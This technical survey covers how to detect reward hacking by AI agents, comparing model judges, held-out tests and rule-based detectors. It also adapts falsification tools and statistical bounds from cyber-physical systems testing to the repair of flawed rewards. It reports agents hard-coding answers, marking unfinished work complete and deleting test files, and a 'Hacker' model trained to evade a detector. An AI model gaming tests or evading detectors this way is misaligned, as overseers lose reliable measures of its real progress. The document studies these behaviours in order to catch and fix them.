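In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways of detecting hacks on 154 hard programming problems. They gave agents a folder containing the problem, the test script and most of the test cases, and held back up to ten cases. They treated passing the visible tests but failing a held-out one as a sign of hacking. Of 14 such submissions, seven were hacks, three were heuristics that did not solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. The held-out tests also missed three heuristic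 solutions that passed every test, and some agents hard-coded answers so badly that they failed even the visible tests.

Detecting edits to the test files worked less well. Most of the alarms came from Google's Gemini deleting the test script after writing a correct solution, apparently as cleanup. The model judges did best. On the problems with clear specifications, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and, as far as Gabor and colleagues could tell, missed no hacks. Its only two misses were on a problem with a faulty test case. But the sample contained only 12 hacks, and people checked few of the submissions that no detector had flagged.

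Kezendirane tested a harder distinction, between hacking and honest failure. Three scripted runs in the study each have a visible score of 1.0 and true progress of 0.5. In one the agent made mistakes, in another it marked unfinished orders complete, and in the third it removed them from the scope. To label the runs, Kezendirane undid the suspicious action and recomputed the score. The score stays at 1.0 for the honest mistakes and drops to 0.5 for the hacks. A repair loop could use this test wherever it can replay a run and identify the suspicious action.

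A judge also needs the right evidence. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task, transcript and outcome for each of 40 runs, but no records from the machine that graded them. The model's accuracy was 36.4%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

| Detector | Material | Hacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 judge (Gabor and colleagues) | Contest programming | 2 of 12 | 1% |
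| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judge (Kezendirane) | Matching orders | 5 of 14 | 1 of 35 honest failures |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge, narrow definition of hacking (Kezendirane) | Matching orders | 1 of 14 | 20 of 35 honest failures |
| Llama 3.1 8B judge, broad definition (Kezendirane) | Matching orders | 10 of 14 | 0 of 35 honest failures |
| Two fixed rules (Kezendirane) | Matching orders | 0 of 14 | 1 of 35 honest failures |
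| Qwen3 235B judge (Wong and colleagues) | Programming | 33% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3 235B judge (Wong and colleagues) | Medical chat | 86% | 3.2% |
| Judge with transcript and outcome only (*BenchShield*) | Agent tasks | 65% | 62.5% |

Larger collections show the same spread. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly cheap models on 5,021 cases from six public datasets. The best reached about 93% accuracy, and false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Five of the models were tested on every dataset. The four strongest of these were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long runs with tool use, which most resemble what a repair loop would produce.

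Deshpande and colleagues built one of those datasets, a collection of 517 transcripts. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models they tested, had a macro F1 score of only 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. Macro F1 is an average that reflects both missed hacks and false alarms, not the share of hacks caught. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. The cheaper models that Quan and colleagues used were right about 80% of the time on a pool that included the same transcripts. The studies used different prompts and measures, which may explain part of the gap.

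### What each error does to the loop

A false alarm puts legitimate behaviour on the list of counterexamples. The repair step then has to lower that behaviour's reward, and because later candidates must fit the whole list, the mistake affects them too until someone removes it. When hacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber the hacks correctly flagged. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5 and reported a model judge with a 4.6% false-alarm rate and a 16.7% miss rate. At those rates, the judge would catch 15 of the hacks and wrongly flag about 35 other runs. A person can remove the false alarms by reviewing the 50 or so flagged runs, which is far less work than reading all 789.

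A missed loophole is harder to correct, because nobody reviews the runs that the judge passed. If the judge passes everything the search finds, the loop ends with the loophole still open. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack and patch graders. Its loop ends for a task after three failed attacks in a row. The patching model can also dismiss a successful attack as a legitimate solution and change nothing. In a separate survey of hackable tasks, the researchers checked a model judge's positive verdicts by hand in 49 environments and found no false alarms, but they report no such check for misses.

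Repeated searching helps if a judge's misses are random, but real misses tend to cluster. If misses were random, a judge that misses one hack in six would miss all of three examples of the same loophole only about once in 200 times. But when Kezendirane showed Gemini 30 runs in which the agent padded its score with extra orders, Gemini usually described the action correctly and never called it manipulation, even when told to flag anything that raised the score without real progress. Thirty more examples would probably not have helped. Another language model might miss the same hacks. Wong and colleagues' results suggest this, because the judges they did not train against lost accuracy together.

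## Searching for counterexamples in simulation

A judge can only assess runs that already exist, and the bad ones may be rare. Engineers who test control systems face the same difficulty, and they search for bad runs with falsifiers. They take a simulator, for instance of a car with an automatic gearbox, write down something the car must never do, and let a program look for pedal movements that make the car do it. The method has five steps:

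1. Write the requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for statements about measured quantities over time.
2. Choose an input, which covers the start state and everything that varies from outside during the run, and simulate it.
3. Compute the robustness of the trajectory, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it doesn't.
4. If the robustness is below zero, stop. The input is a counterexample.
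5. Otherwise pass the input and its robustness to an optimiser, which proposes a new input, and go back to step 2.

A pass-or-fail result would be enough for step 4 but not for step 5. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) points out that falsifiers typically rely on hill climbing, and a pass-or-fail result doesn't show the optimiser which changes bring it closer to a violation. A car that peaks at 119 and a car that never moves both satisfy a speed limit of 120, but the first is a much better place to continue the search.

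### Computing robustness

Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined robustness for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, gave the definition for STL itself. Write $x(t)$ for the measured signals at time $t$ and $h$ for any function of them. Four rules cover most requirements:

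| Formula | Meaning | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ (a predicate) | The margin $h$ is not negative now | $h(x(t))$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | Both hold | The smaller of the two robustness values |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds always, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | The minimum robustness of $\varphi$ over that window |
| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds eventually, at some moment in that window | The maximum robustness of $\varphi$ over that window |

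"Not" reverses the sign, and "or" takes the larger of two values.

Take an invented four-second run of a self-driving car. The car must always keep at least 5 metres from the car ahead and must at some point reach 20 metres a second:

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}_{[0,4]}(\text{gap} - 5 \ge 0) \;\wedge\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,4]}(\text{speed} - 20 \ge 0)$$

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
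| Gap (metres) | 12 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Speed (metres a second) | 10 | 14 | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| Gap − 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Speed − 20 | −10 | −6 | −3 | −2 | −4 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the third row, which is 1, so the car kept its distance with a metre to spare. "Eventually" takes the maximum of the fourth row, which is −2, because the car came within 2 metres per second of the target speed but never reached it. "And" takes the smaller of 1 and −2, so the robustness of the run is −2. Because this is negative, the run is a counterexample.

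The standard test problem is a simulated car with an automatic gearbox, where the optimiser controls the throttle and the brake. One of its requirements, AT1, is that the speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows two inputs that differ only in how long the car is at full throttle. With the shorter period, the car peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds and the robustness is +0.42, although the car passes 120 shortly afterwards. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21.

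### S-TaLiRo and Breach

The tools describe a signal by a few control points and fill in the curve between them, because no optimiser can search over every possible movement of a pedal. In the AT1 example, seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake reduce the problem to a search over ten numbers.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes two MATLAB toolboxes, S-TaLiRo and Breach, as benchmark standards. S-TaLiRo users supply a simulation model, a range of start states, limits on the input signals and a requirement in metric temporal logic. In *S-TaLiRo*, Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues offered a choice of optimiser, either ant colony optimisation or a Monte Carlo search that samples at random with a bias towards low robustness. If the search runs out of time, the tool returns the least robust run it found, which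 may show the engineer where to look next.

Their demonstration used a building with ten rooms and four heaters, in which no room may fall below its own minimum temperature. The search had fourteen numbers to choose: ten starting temperatures between 17 and 18 degrees, and four control points for one outside input. It found a run with a robustness of −0.429.

Annapureddy and colleagues noted that Breach could compute robustness but could not yet falsify arbitrary models built in Simulink, MATLAB's simulation environment. Breach later gained this ability. *BreachFlows* (Donzé, 2020) describes it as a modular tool that generates inputs, monitors requirements and steers the inputs towards a violation, with users in universities and the car industry.

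Breach and S-TaLiRo now differ mainly in how they search. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) lists the settings each team chose for that yearly competition. Breach first tried up to 64 "corner" inputs, with every control point at its minimum or maximum. It then added samples spread evenly over the space to reach a total of 100, and started a local search (the Nelder–Mead method) from the most promising ones. S-TaLiRo mostly used a stochastic optimiser with adaptive restarts. For the gearbox, Breach used three throttle points and two brake points and could move them in time. S-TaLiRo spaced its points evenly in time and, for most requirements, used seven for the throttle and three for the brake.

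### How well the tools do

The 2026 competition had eight entrants, several built on S-TaLiRo or Breach. Each tool got ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*). The models include the gearbox, a fuel controller, a line of five cars chasing each other, a pacemaker and a steam condenser controlled by a neural network.

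The table compares four of the tools with plain random sampling. Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python version of S-TaLiRo and uses Bayesian optimisation here. ForeSee builds on Breach. CRLFal trains a reinforcement-learning agent to break the requirement, and GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to propose inputs. Each cell gives the number of successful trials out of ten and, in brackets, the mean number of simulations in those trials. All results use the competition's fixed format for input signals.

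| Requirement | Random | Ψ-TaLiRo | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| AT2: engine below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (14) | 7 (52) | 10 (21) | 10 (1) |
| AT54: no leaving fourth gear within 2.5 s of entering it | 10 (48) | 10 (37) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| AT6b: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 6 (782) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
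| PM: pacemaker delivers 8 to 15 paces in 10 s | 6 (576) | 10 (201) | 0 | not run | 10 (5) |

Random sampling does surprisingly well. Excluding five synthetic models, it falsified 15 of 24 requirements in all ten trials. *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues, 2011) had found guided search more consistent than uniform sampling. The 2026 figures support this on AT1 but not on AT6b, where Ψ-TaLiRo failed in four trials and random sampling in none. However, Ψ-TaLiRo was at a disadvantage because it shared one budget of 1,500 simulations across all of a model's requirements. A falsifier's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without a random baseline.

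Random sampling fails on AT1 because the car has to be at or near full throttle, with no brake, for most of 20 seconds, and independent random draws almost never produce that. GPT-5 proposed a counterexample on its first attempt in every trial, presumably because its training data covered how throttles work. It had no such advantage on AT54, where it needed more than three times as many simulations as random sampling. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool that also gives the language model the output signals and the time when robustness was lowest. Their tool needed the fewest simulations on 14 of 21 requirements. The gearbox problem has been public since 2014, so it may also have been in the models' training data.

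Guiding the search towards a known counterexample did not help every tool. In ATheNA, engineers add a hand-written score to the robustness, and for AT1 their score rewarded high throttle and low brake. ATheNA's optimiser, simulated annealing, still found no counterexample in any of the ten trials.

The format of the input can matter more than the optimiser. Another gearbox requirement forbids leaving first gear within 2.5 seconds of entering it. Ψ-TaLiRo never found a violation with smoothly interpolated pedal signals, but with signals that jump between levels it found one in all ten trials, after about ten simulations on average. In reward repair, the designer's choice of what can vary between configurations can therefore determine whether the search finds a loophole at all.

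No tool in the 2026 results found a violation of the steam condenser's requirement, although S-TaLiRo had found one years earlier by combining simulated annealing with a local search based on optimal control. Someone who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was safe.

### Searching for a failure of the reward

The method is not limited to gearboxes. *PSY-TaLiRo* (2021) introduced Ψ-TaLiRo, which lets the user plug in any function that accepts the optimiser's inputs and returns a trajectory. A trained policy running in its simulator is such a function, with the configuration as its input. But the falsifier will also find failures caused by training, so a search for faults in the reward must also look for a high proxy return.

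Hold the policy $\pi$ fixed, and let $\tau_e$ be its trajectory in configuration $e$, with proxy return $\hat r(\tau_e)$. Let $b(e)$ be the return of the best acceptable trajectory anyone has found in that configuration. The search should then minimise

$$C(e) = \max\left(\frac{\rho(\varphi, \tau_e)}{s_\rho},\; \frac{b(e) - \varepsilon - \hat r(\tau_e)}{s_r}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the robustness, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for near-optimal behaviour, and $s_\rho$ and $s_r$ are positive constants that bring the two terms to a similar size. $C(e)$ is negative exactly when the run violates the requirement and also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the acceptable run, or above it.

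No published falsifier appears to use this objective, but existing tools could use it with almost no changes. The robustness of an "or" formula is the larger of the robustness values of its two parts, so $C(e)$ is, up to scaling, the robustness of the formula "either $\varphi$ holds or the return is at most $b(e) - \varepsilon$". The simulator only has to output the return and the baseline alongside its other signals.

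In the boat race, suppose the requirement is to come within 10 metres of the finish at some point in the first 30 steps. The robustness is then 10 minus the boat's smallest distance from the finish in that time. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 and both scaling constants 1, and suppose the direct route earns 15 points in all three of these configurations:

| Configuration | What the boat does | Robustness | Return | $C(e)$ |
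|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain course | Finishes in 20 steps | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Reappearing checkpoint | Circles 120 metres from the finish, then races home | −110 | 30 | −16 |
| Rock near the start | Gets stuck 150 metres from the finish | −140 | 2 | 12 |

An ordinary falsifier would rank the rock as the worst case. Rewriting the reward would not help there, because the boat already loses 13 points by getting stuck. The combined objective selects the checkpoint instead.

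High proxy return alone is not enough either. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trained one agent on a proxy reward alone and another with an added constraint against covering up dirt. Both ended with a proxy return of 23. The first covered dirt twice, delivered none and had a true reward of 0, while the second covered none and had a true reward of 2 out of a possible 4. A search guided by proxy return alone could not distinguish these runs. The tie is also a reason to include $\varepsilon$, since an agent can still exploit a loophole that earns the same proxy return as doing the task properly.

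A weighted average of the two terms, in the style of ATheNA, would be simpler, but a run with a very high return and no violation might then score better than a real counterexample.

The weak point of the formula is the baseline $b(e)$. Some configurations offer more reward than others, so a single threshold would flag runs just because they took place in a high-reward configuration. The designer therefore needs a separate baseline for each configuration, perhaps from a scripted controller. If that controller is poor, the search will attribute runs to a fault in the reward function even when a better acceptable run would have outscored them.

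### Training a second agent to find the loophole

With the policy fixed, the search can only find loopholes that this policy already uses, so it would probably find nothing wrong with the small networks that learned to merge in the traffic experiments. To test the reward itself, the search has to range over policies as well. For one configuration, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta(\hat r, e) = \max_{\pi \text{ violates } \varphi} J_{\hat r}(\pi, e) \;-\; \max_{\pi \text{ satisfies } \varphi} J_{\hat r}(\pi, e),$$

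the most that a rule-breaking policy can earn minus the most that a rule-abiding one can. The reward has a loophole in $e$ if $\Delta \ge -\varepsilon$. With the race's 0.3 penalty per step, $\Delta$ is $6 - 9 = -3$ when the checkpoint reappears every four steps, and $11 - 9 = 2$ when it reappears every three.

One way to estimate $\Delta$ is to train two agents. The first receives $\hat r(\tau) - \lambda \max(0, \rho(\varphi, \tau))$, where $\lambda$ is a large constant. The penalty applies only while the agent obeys the requirement, so after a slight violation it has no incentive to violate it further and can focus on proxy return. The second agent receives the same reward with the sign of $\rho$ reversed. Both maxima then depend on how well the agents were trained. If the first is undertrained, the estimate misses a loophole, and if the second is undertrained, a sound reward looks faulty.

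This exact comparison does not seem to have been published, though researchers have been training agents as falsifiers for years. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to control the pedals of the simulated car. The agent could observe the car and react, whereas an ordinary optimiser fixes the whole pedal signal in advance. At each step the agent received a reward of $e^{-\rho} - 1$, where $\rho$ is the robustness at that moment. A margin of 2 earns −0.86, while a violation by 2 earns 6.4, so the total reward depends mostly on the worst moments, roughly like the minimum used to compute the robustness of "always".

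Akazaki and colleagues ran each method 20 times, with up to 200 simulations per run. For a speed limit that applied throughout the simulation, one of two learning algorithms found a counterexample in every run, with a median of 63 simulations, and the other found one in 65% of runs. Simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to its best samples, never found one. For a requirement about gear changes, the cross-entropy method succeeded in 85% of runs and the two learning algorithms in 75% and 10%. Akazaki and colleagues suggest that learning is less effective there because every variable in the formula takes discrete values. The weaker learning algorithm also tended to choose extreme pedal positions, which do not break this requirement.

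Their agent was the driver, so it searched over policies, but only for violations. Adding the proxy return to its reward would turn it into the rule-breaking agent described above.

Later work mostly gave the adversary control of the surroundings instead. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* treated a trained driving policy and its simulator as one black box and used the cross-entropy method to choose the position, speed and acceleration of the car in front. At first the policy trained without an adversary, because early interference slowed its learning. The front car always started at least a safe stopping distance ahead, so the task was solvable. In test traffic, policies trained this way broke the safety requirement less often than policies trained with a neural-network adversary or without an adversary.

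Müller and colleagues found that ships need a more careful search objective. Their rules have the form "if two ships are on course to collide, the one that must give way turns in time", so a run in which the ships never meet satisfies them trivially. Their search therefore first brings the ships into an encounter, then minimises the robustness of the response. The other ship must obey its own traffic rules throughout, so that any violation is the fault of the policy under test. A search for reward loopholes needs a similar restriction, because a configuration in which no policy could behave acceptably is not evidence against the reward.

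CRLFal, from 2026, follows Akazaki and colleagues' approach but gives the agent a more informative reward. At each step, it calculates how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation and rewards the agent for that contribution. It was limited to 100 simulations per trial. On a requirement with three nested time conditions for the chasing cars, it succeeded in eight out of ten trials, after about 44 simulations on average. ForeSee also succeeded eight times but took about 523 simulations, and random sampling never succeeded.

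All these adversaries search for bad behaviour regardless of how much proxy reward it earns. For language models, by contrast, *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains a "Hacker" to earn a high score from a learned proxy reward while escaping a detector.

### Where the search breaks down

Robustness can be flat over large regions. In the four-second car run, only the speed at second 3 determines the final value of −2, so driving a little faster at any other second would not change it. Discrete signals, such as whether a gear is engaged or whether a grader awards 1 or 0, make the problem worse because they have no intermediate values. A guided search does no better than guessing in a flat region. One remedy is to replace the pass-or-fail result with a measured quantity, such as the distance from the finish. Another is CRLFal's step-by-step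 credit.

Mixed units cause a different problem. Suppose a requirement limits the engine to 4,750 rpm and the speed to 120, and a run reaches 4,700 rpm and a speed of 100. The margins are 50 and 20. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller margin, so the optimiser tries to raise the speed, even though the engine is within about 1% of its limit and the speed is 17% short. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) rescales robustness to lie between 0 and 1, so that closeness to violation is proportional rather than absolute. ForeSee chooses one part of the formula at a time and tries to violate it, which avoids comparing the margins. The combined objective $C(e)$ has the same problem because it compares metres with points. A poor choice of $s_\rho$ and $s_r$ cannot produce a false counterexample, but it can send the search in the wrong direction.

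Simulation may also be slow. Ψ-TaLiRo used an average of 1,132 simulations on AT1, which would take 47 days at an hour each. ARIsTEO, another competition entrant, is designed for slow simulators. It searches a fast approximation of the simulator, checks any failure on the real simulator, and refines the approximation if the failure does not occur there. The approximation is less accurate, however, and on AT6b ARIsTEO succeeded in only four trials, while random sampling on the real simulator succeeded in ten.

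In reward repair, the training run after each repair usually takes longer than the search for counterexamples. Suppose a simulation takes ten seconds and training takes six hours. A search with 500 simulations then takes under an hour and a half, and twenty rounds of search and training take about six days, five of them for training. Estimating $\Delta$ in 30 configurations needs 60 training runs, or 15 days, for a single candidate reward. A designer can save time by starting each search from the configurations that failed before, or by continuing to train the old policy. Continuing with the old policy is riskier, because it may keep its old behavior and miss a loophole that a policy trained from scratch would find.

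The search can only find violations of requirements that someone has written down. If $\varphi$ requires only that the boat stay on the course, the circling boat has positive robustness in every configuration and the search will end without a counterexample. A designer could instead drop $\varphi$, search for configurations where the return exceeds $b(e)$ by a suspicious amount, and send those runs to a human or model judge. This would catch the boat, which earns 30 points where the direct route earns 15, but it would miss the cleaning agent, whose return of 23 was no higher than that of the agent that didn't cheat.

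## How much of the configuration space a search covers

Ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion configurations. At ten seconds per simulation, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years, so every real search leaves nearly all of the space untested.

If a guided falsifier finds nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that no loophole is left. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) reports that, for one requirement on the line of five cars, different tools succeeded in anywhere from one to ten out of ten trials. A tool that succeeds in one trial in ten will find nothing in ten straight trials about 35% of the time. A tool's success rate on a failure that has not yet been found is also unknown.

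### What a clean random test proves

Random testing is less efficient, but its empty results have a simple numerical meaning. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn configuration makes the trained policy fail. Then $N$ independent runs all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

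After $N$ runs with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about $3/N$, which is 1% for 300 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. The confidence level means that if the true failure probability were 1% or more, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses Hoeffding's inequality to give a different bound for the same situation. The probability that the failure rate is $p_0$ or more is at most $2e^{-2Np_0^2}$. This bound is much weaker, since 300 runs without a failure only support a failure rate below 7.8%, and reaching 1% takes about 18,400 runs.

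The $3/N$ bound holds for one policy, one sampling distribution and one judge. Suppose a boat fails only on courses with a three-step checkpoint, and the designer's sampler produces one such course in 1,000 draws. A test of 300 runs will miss these courses 74% of the time, and the 1% bound will still be correct, since the failure rate under that sampler is 0.1%. But if half of the real courses have a three-step checkpoint, the boat will fail on half of the real courses. A judge that misses a random sixth of failures raises the bound from 1% to 1.2%. If the judge misses every failure of one kind, the bound does not cover that kind.

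### Measures of coverage

A designer who has no believable probability distribution can instead measure how well the tests cover the configuration space. Several measures do this, but each misses something.

Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test. It is hard to compute in many dimensions, so testers often lay down a grid of $n$ points with spacing $\delta$ and use an average:

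$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from grid point $j$ to the nearest test. Coverage is 1 when every grid point has a test on it. The measure cannot detect a failing region that fits between grid points, and a finer grid soon becomes unaffordable. With ten values for each of ten parameters, 300 tests leave the coverage close to zero wherever the designer puts them.

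Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests are spread. It is the largest difference, over all boxes, between a box's share of the tests and its share of the volume. A box that takes up 10% of the space, for example, should hold 30 of 300 tests. Small holes barely affect the measure, because an empty box with 0.01% of the volume has a difference of only 0.0001. Star discrepancy is widely used in numerical integration, where it bounds the error. *Open Loop Hyperparameter Optimization and Determinantal Point Processes* (2017) argues that dispersion suits optimisation better, and looking for a loophole is an optimisation problem.

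Combinatorial coverage measures whether the tests include every combination of values for any $k$ parameters. *FairSense* (2025) notes that 12 configurations can cover all pairs for ten yes-or-no parameters, while full enumeration takes 1,024. With ten values per parameter, covering all pairs takes at least 100 tests, and all triples at least 1,000. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests of self-driving cars, scores pairs as well as single values because driving failures often come from an interaction between context and behaviour. Pairwise coverage can still miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. In the boat race, for instance, circling is worthwhile only if the checkpoint reappears quickly, the step penalty is low and the time limit allows many laps.

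State coverage is the fraction of states that the system has visited during testing. If many states are unreachable, coverage never gets near 1, so testers also look at growth, the gain in coverage per additional test. They stop when growth levels off, but this also happens when a search is stuck. If the simulator or the reward contains an automaton, testers can count its transitions as well. *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators (Extended Report)* (2025) similarly uses a simulator's discrete modes, and needs no written requirement. Transition coverage ignores repetition, so a boat that hits the same checkpoint twice covers the "hit again" transition as fully as one that circles for fifteen laps, although only the second is exploiting the loophole.

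These numbers are useful for finding neglected parts of the space, but none of them is a probability of safety. Even with 95% coverage, the policy could fail often.

### Estimating how much of the space fails

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) adds an estimate of this kind to a guided search. The algorithm divides the space into boxes, runs simulations in each and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts robustness at untested points and the uncertainty of those predictions. It labels a box safe if the predicted range lies entirely above zero, and violating if the range lies entirely below zero. It splits the undecided boxes and tests them further, favouring points where robustness seems likely to be low. At the end, it estimates the share of the space's volume that violates the requirement.

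Pedrielli and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. They varied three starting angles and required the aircraft to stay above the ground for 15 seconds. They repeated the search 50 times at each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per repetition. The estimates from uniform random sampling used 250,000 samples.

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found one | Part-X estimate of failing volume, per million (upper limit) |
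|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 687 (702) |
| 2,338 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 4.9 (12) |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.3 (9.3) |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3.1 (8.8) |
| 2,350 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.004 (0.05) |
| 2,400 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |

At 2,338.4 feet, random sampling alone would have suggested that the aircraft was safe, but the lowest point of any Part-X run was 0.04 feet below ground. At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a crash, and the lowest point of any Part-X run was 0.06 feet above ground. Part-X still estimated that about three millionths of the space might fail, though the extra tenth of a foot probably removed the last crash.

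The estimate is accurate only if the fitted models are. The theory assumes that robustness is smooth within each region and that the Gaussian process has the right settings. A trained policy may switch abruptly from racing to circling, and unless one of the simulated configurations produces circling, the model has no data from which to predict the jump. The example also had only three dimensions. Splitting each of ten dimensions in half gives 1,024 boxes, so 5,000 simulations would average fewer than five per box. Pedrielli and colleagues left higher dimensions for later work.

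*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes guarantees that rely on Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast a quantity can change. If robustness changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between configurations, a run with positive robustness $\rho$ rules out failures within a distance $\rho/L$ of its configuration. Abrupt switches are a problem here too, because they can make $L$ so large that each run rules out failures only very close to its own configuration.

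### Conformal and scenario bounds

Conformal prediction requires random draws but does not assume smoothness. Suppose a tester records the robustness of 300 random runs. Another random run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 301, so the chance that it has the lowest robustness is 1/301, or 0.33%. If the worst of the 300 runs kept 2 metres of margin, the next run has at most a 0.33% chance of keeping less. This figure is lower than the 1% from the $3/N$ rule because it is an average over all the sets of 300 runs the tester might have drawn, while the $3/N$ rule has to hold for 95% of them. *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (2020) uses conformal intervals around predicted robustness to label parameter regions safe or unsafe, again for a distribution that the user supplies.

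A repair loop also uses configurations to choose the design, which the methods so far do not allow for. Scenario optimisation does. A designer draws $N$ random configurations, each of which imposes a constraint, and picks the best design that satisfies all of them. Let $d$ be the number of adjustable numbers in the design and $V$ the probability that a new random configuration violates its constraint. A bound due to Campi and Garatti, which O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, connect formally to conformal prediction, limits the risk of an unlucky draw:

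$$\Pr[V > \epsilon] \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i} \epsilon^i (1-\epsilon)^{N-i}$$

With $d = 1$ the sum reduces to $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which gives the $3/N$ rule again. For a reward with six weights and 300 configurations, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives $\epsilon \approx 3.5\%$. Fitting six weights to the tests therefore weakens the bound from 1% to 3.5%, and getting back to 1% takes about 1,050 configurations.

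The bound requires the constraints to be convex, meaning that if two designs satisfy a constraint, every mixture of them does too. The program must also have exactly one best solution. Some reward repair problems meet these conditions. If each configuration comes with a recorded good trajectory and a recorded bad one, requiring the good one to score higher by a fixed margin is a constraint that is linear in the weights and therefore convex. The designer could then say with 95% confidence that the chosen weights will misrank fewer than 3.5% of new pairs drawn in the same way.

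*Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) explains that convexity is used in the proof only to cap at $d$ the number of support scenarios, the configurations whose removal would change the solution. Training a policy on those weights offers no such cap, since a small change in one weight can change which strategy is best. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, note that for general non-convex problems the number may be as large as $N$. The designer can still get a bound afterwards by finding a minimal set of configurations that gives the same solution. If six of the 300 are enough, the formula Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues use gives a bound of about 5.1% at 95% confidence, but if the solution needs all 300 there is no guarantee. Finding the set may mean removing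 configurations one at a time and solving again. In reward repair, each removal would require at least one training run.

The bound doesn't apply to a list of counterexamples either. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) shows that a repair loop solves a series of scenario programs, but the bound assumes independent random draws, and the loop finds its configurations by searching for violations.

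### Searching for rare failures

If failures are very rare, random testing mostly produces runs without failures. Adaptive stress testing trains an agent as the falsifier, as Akazaki and colleagues did, but steers it towards plausible failures. At each step the agent's reward is the log probability of its disturbance, and it receives a large penalty if the episode ends without a failure.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck, and the agent added noise to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle was. In 2,000 runs with random noise there were no collisions, which puts the failure rate below 0.15% for that noise model. The trained agent caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

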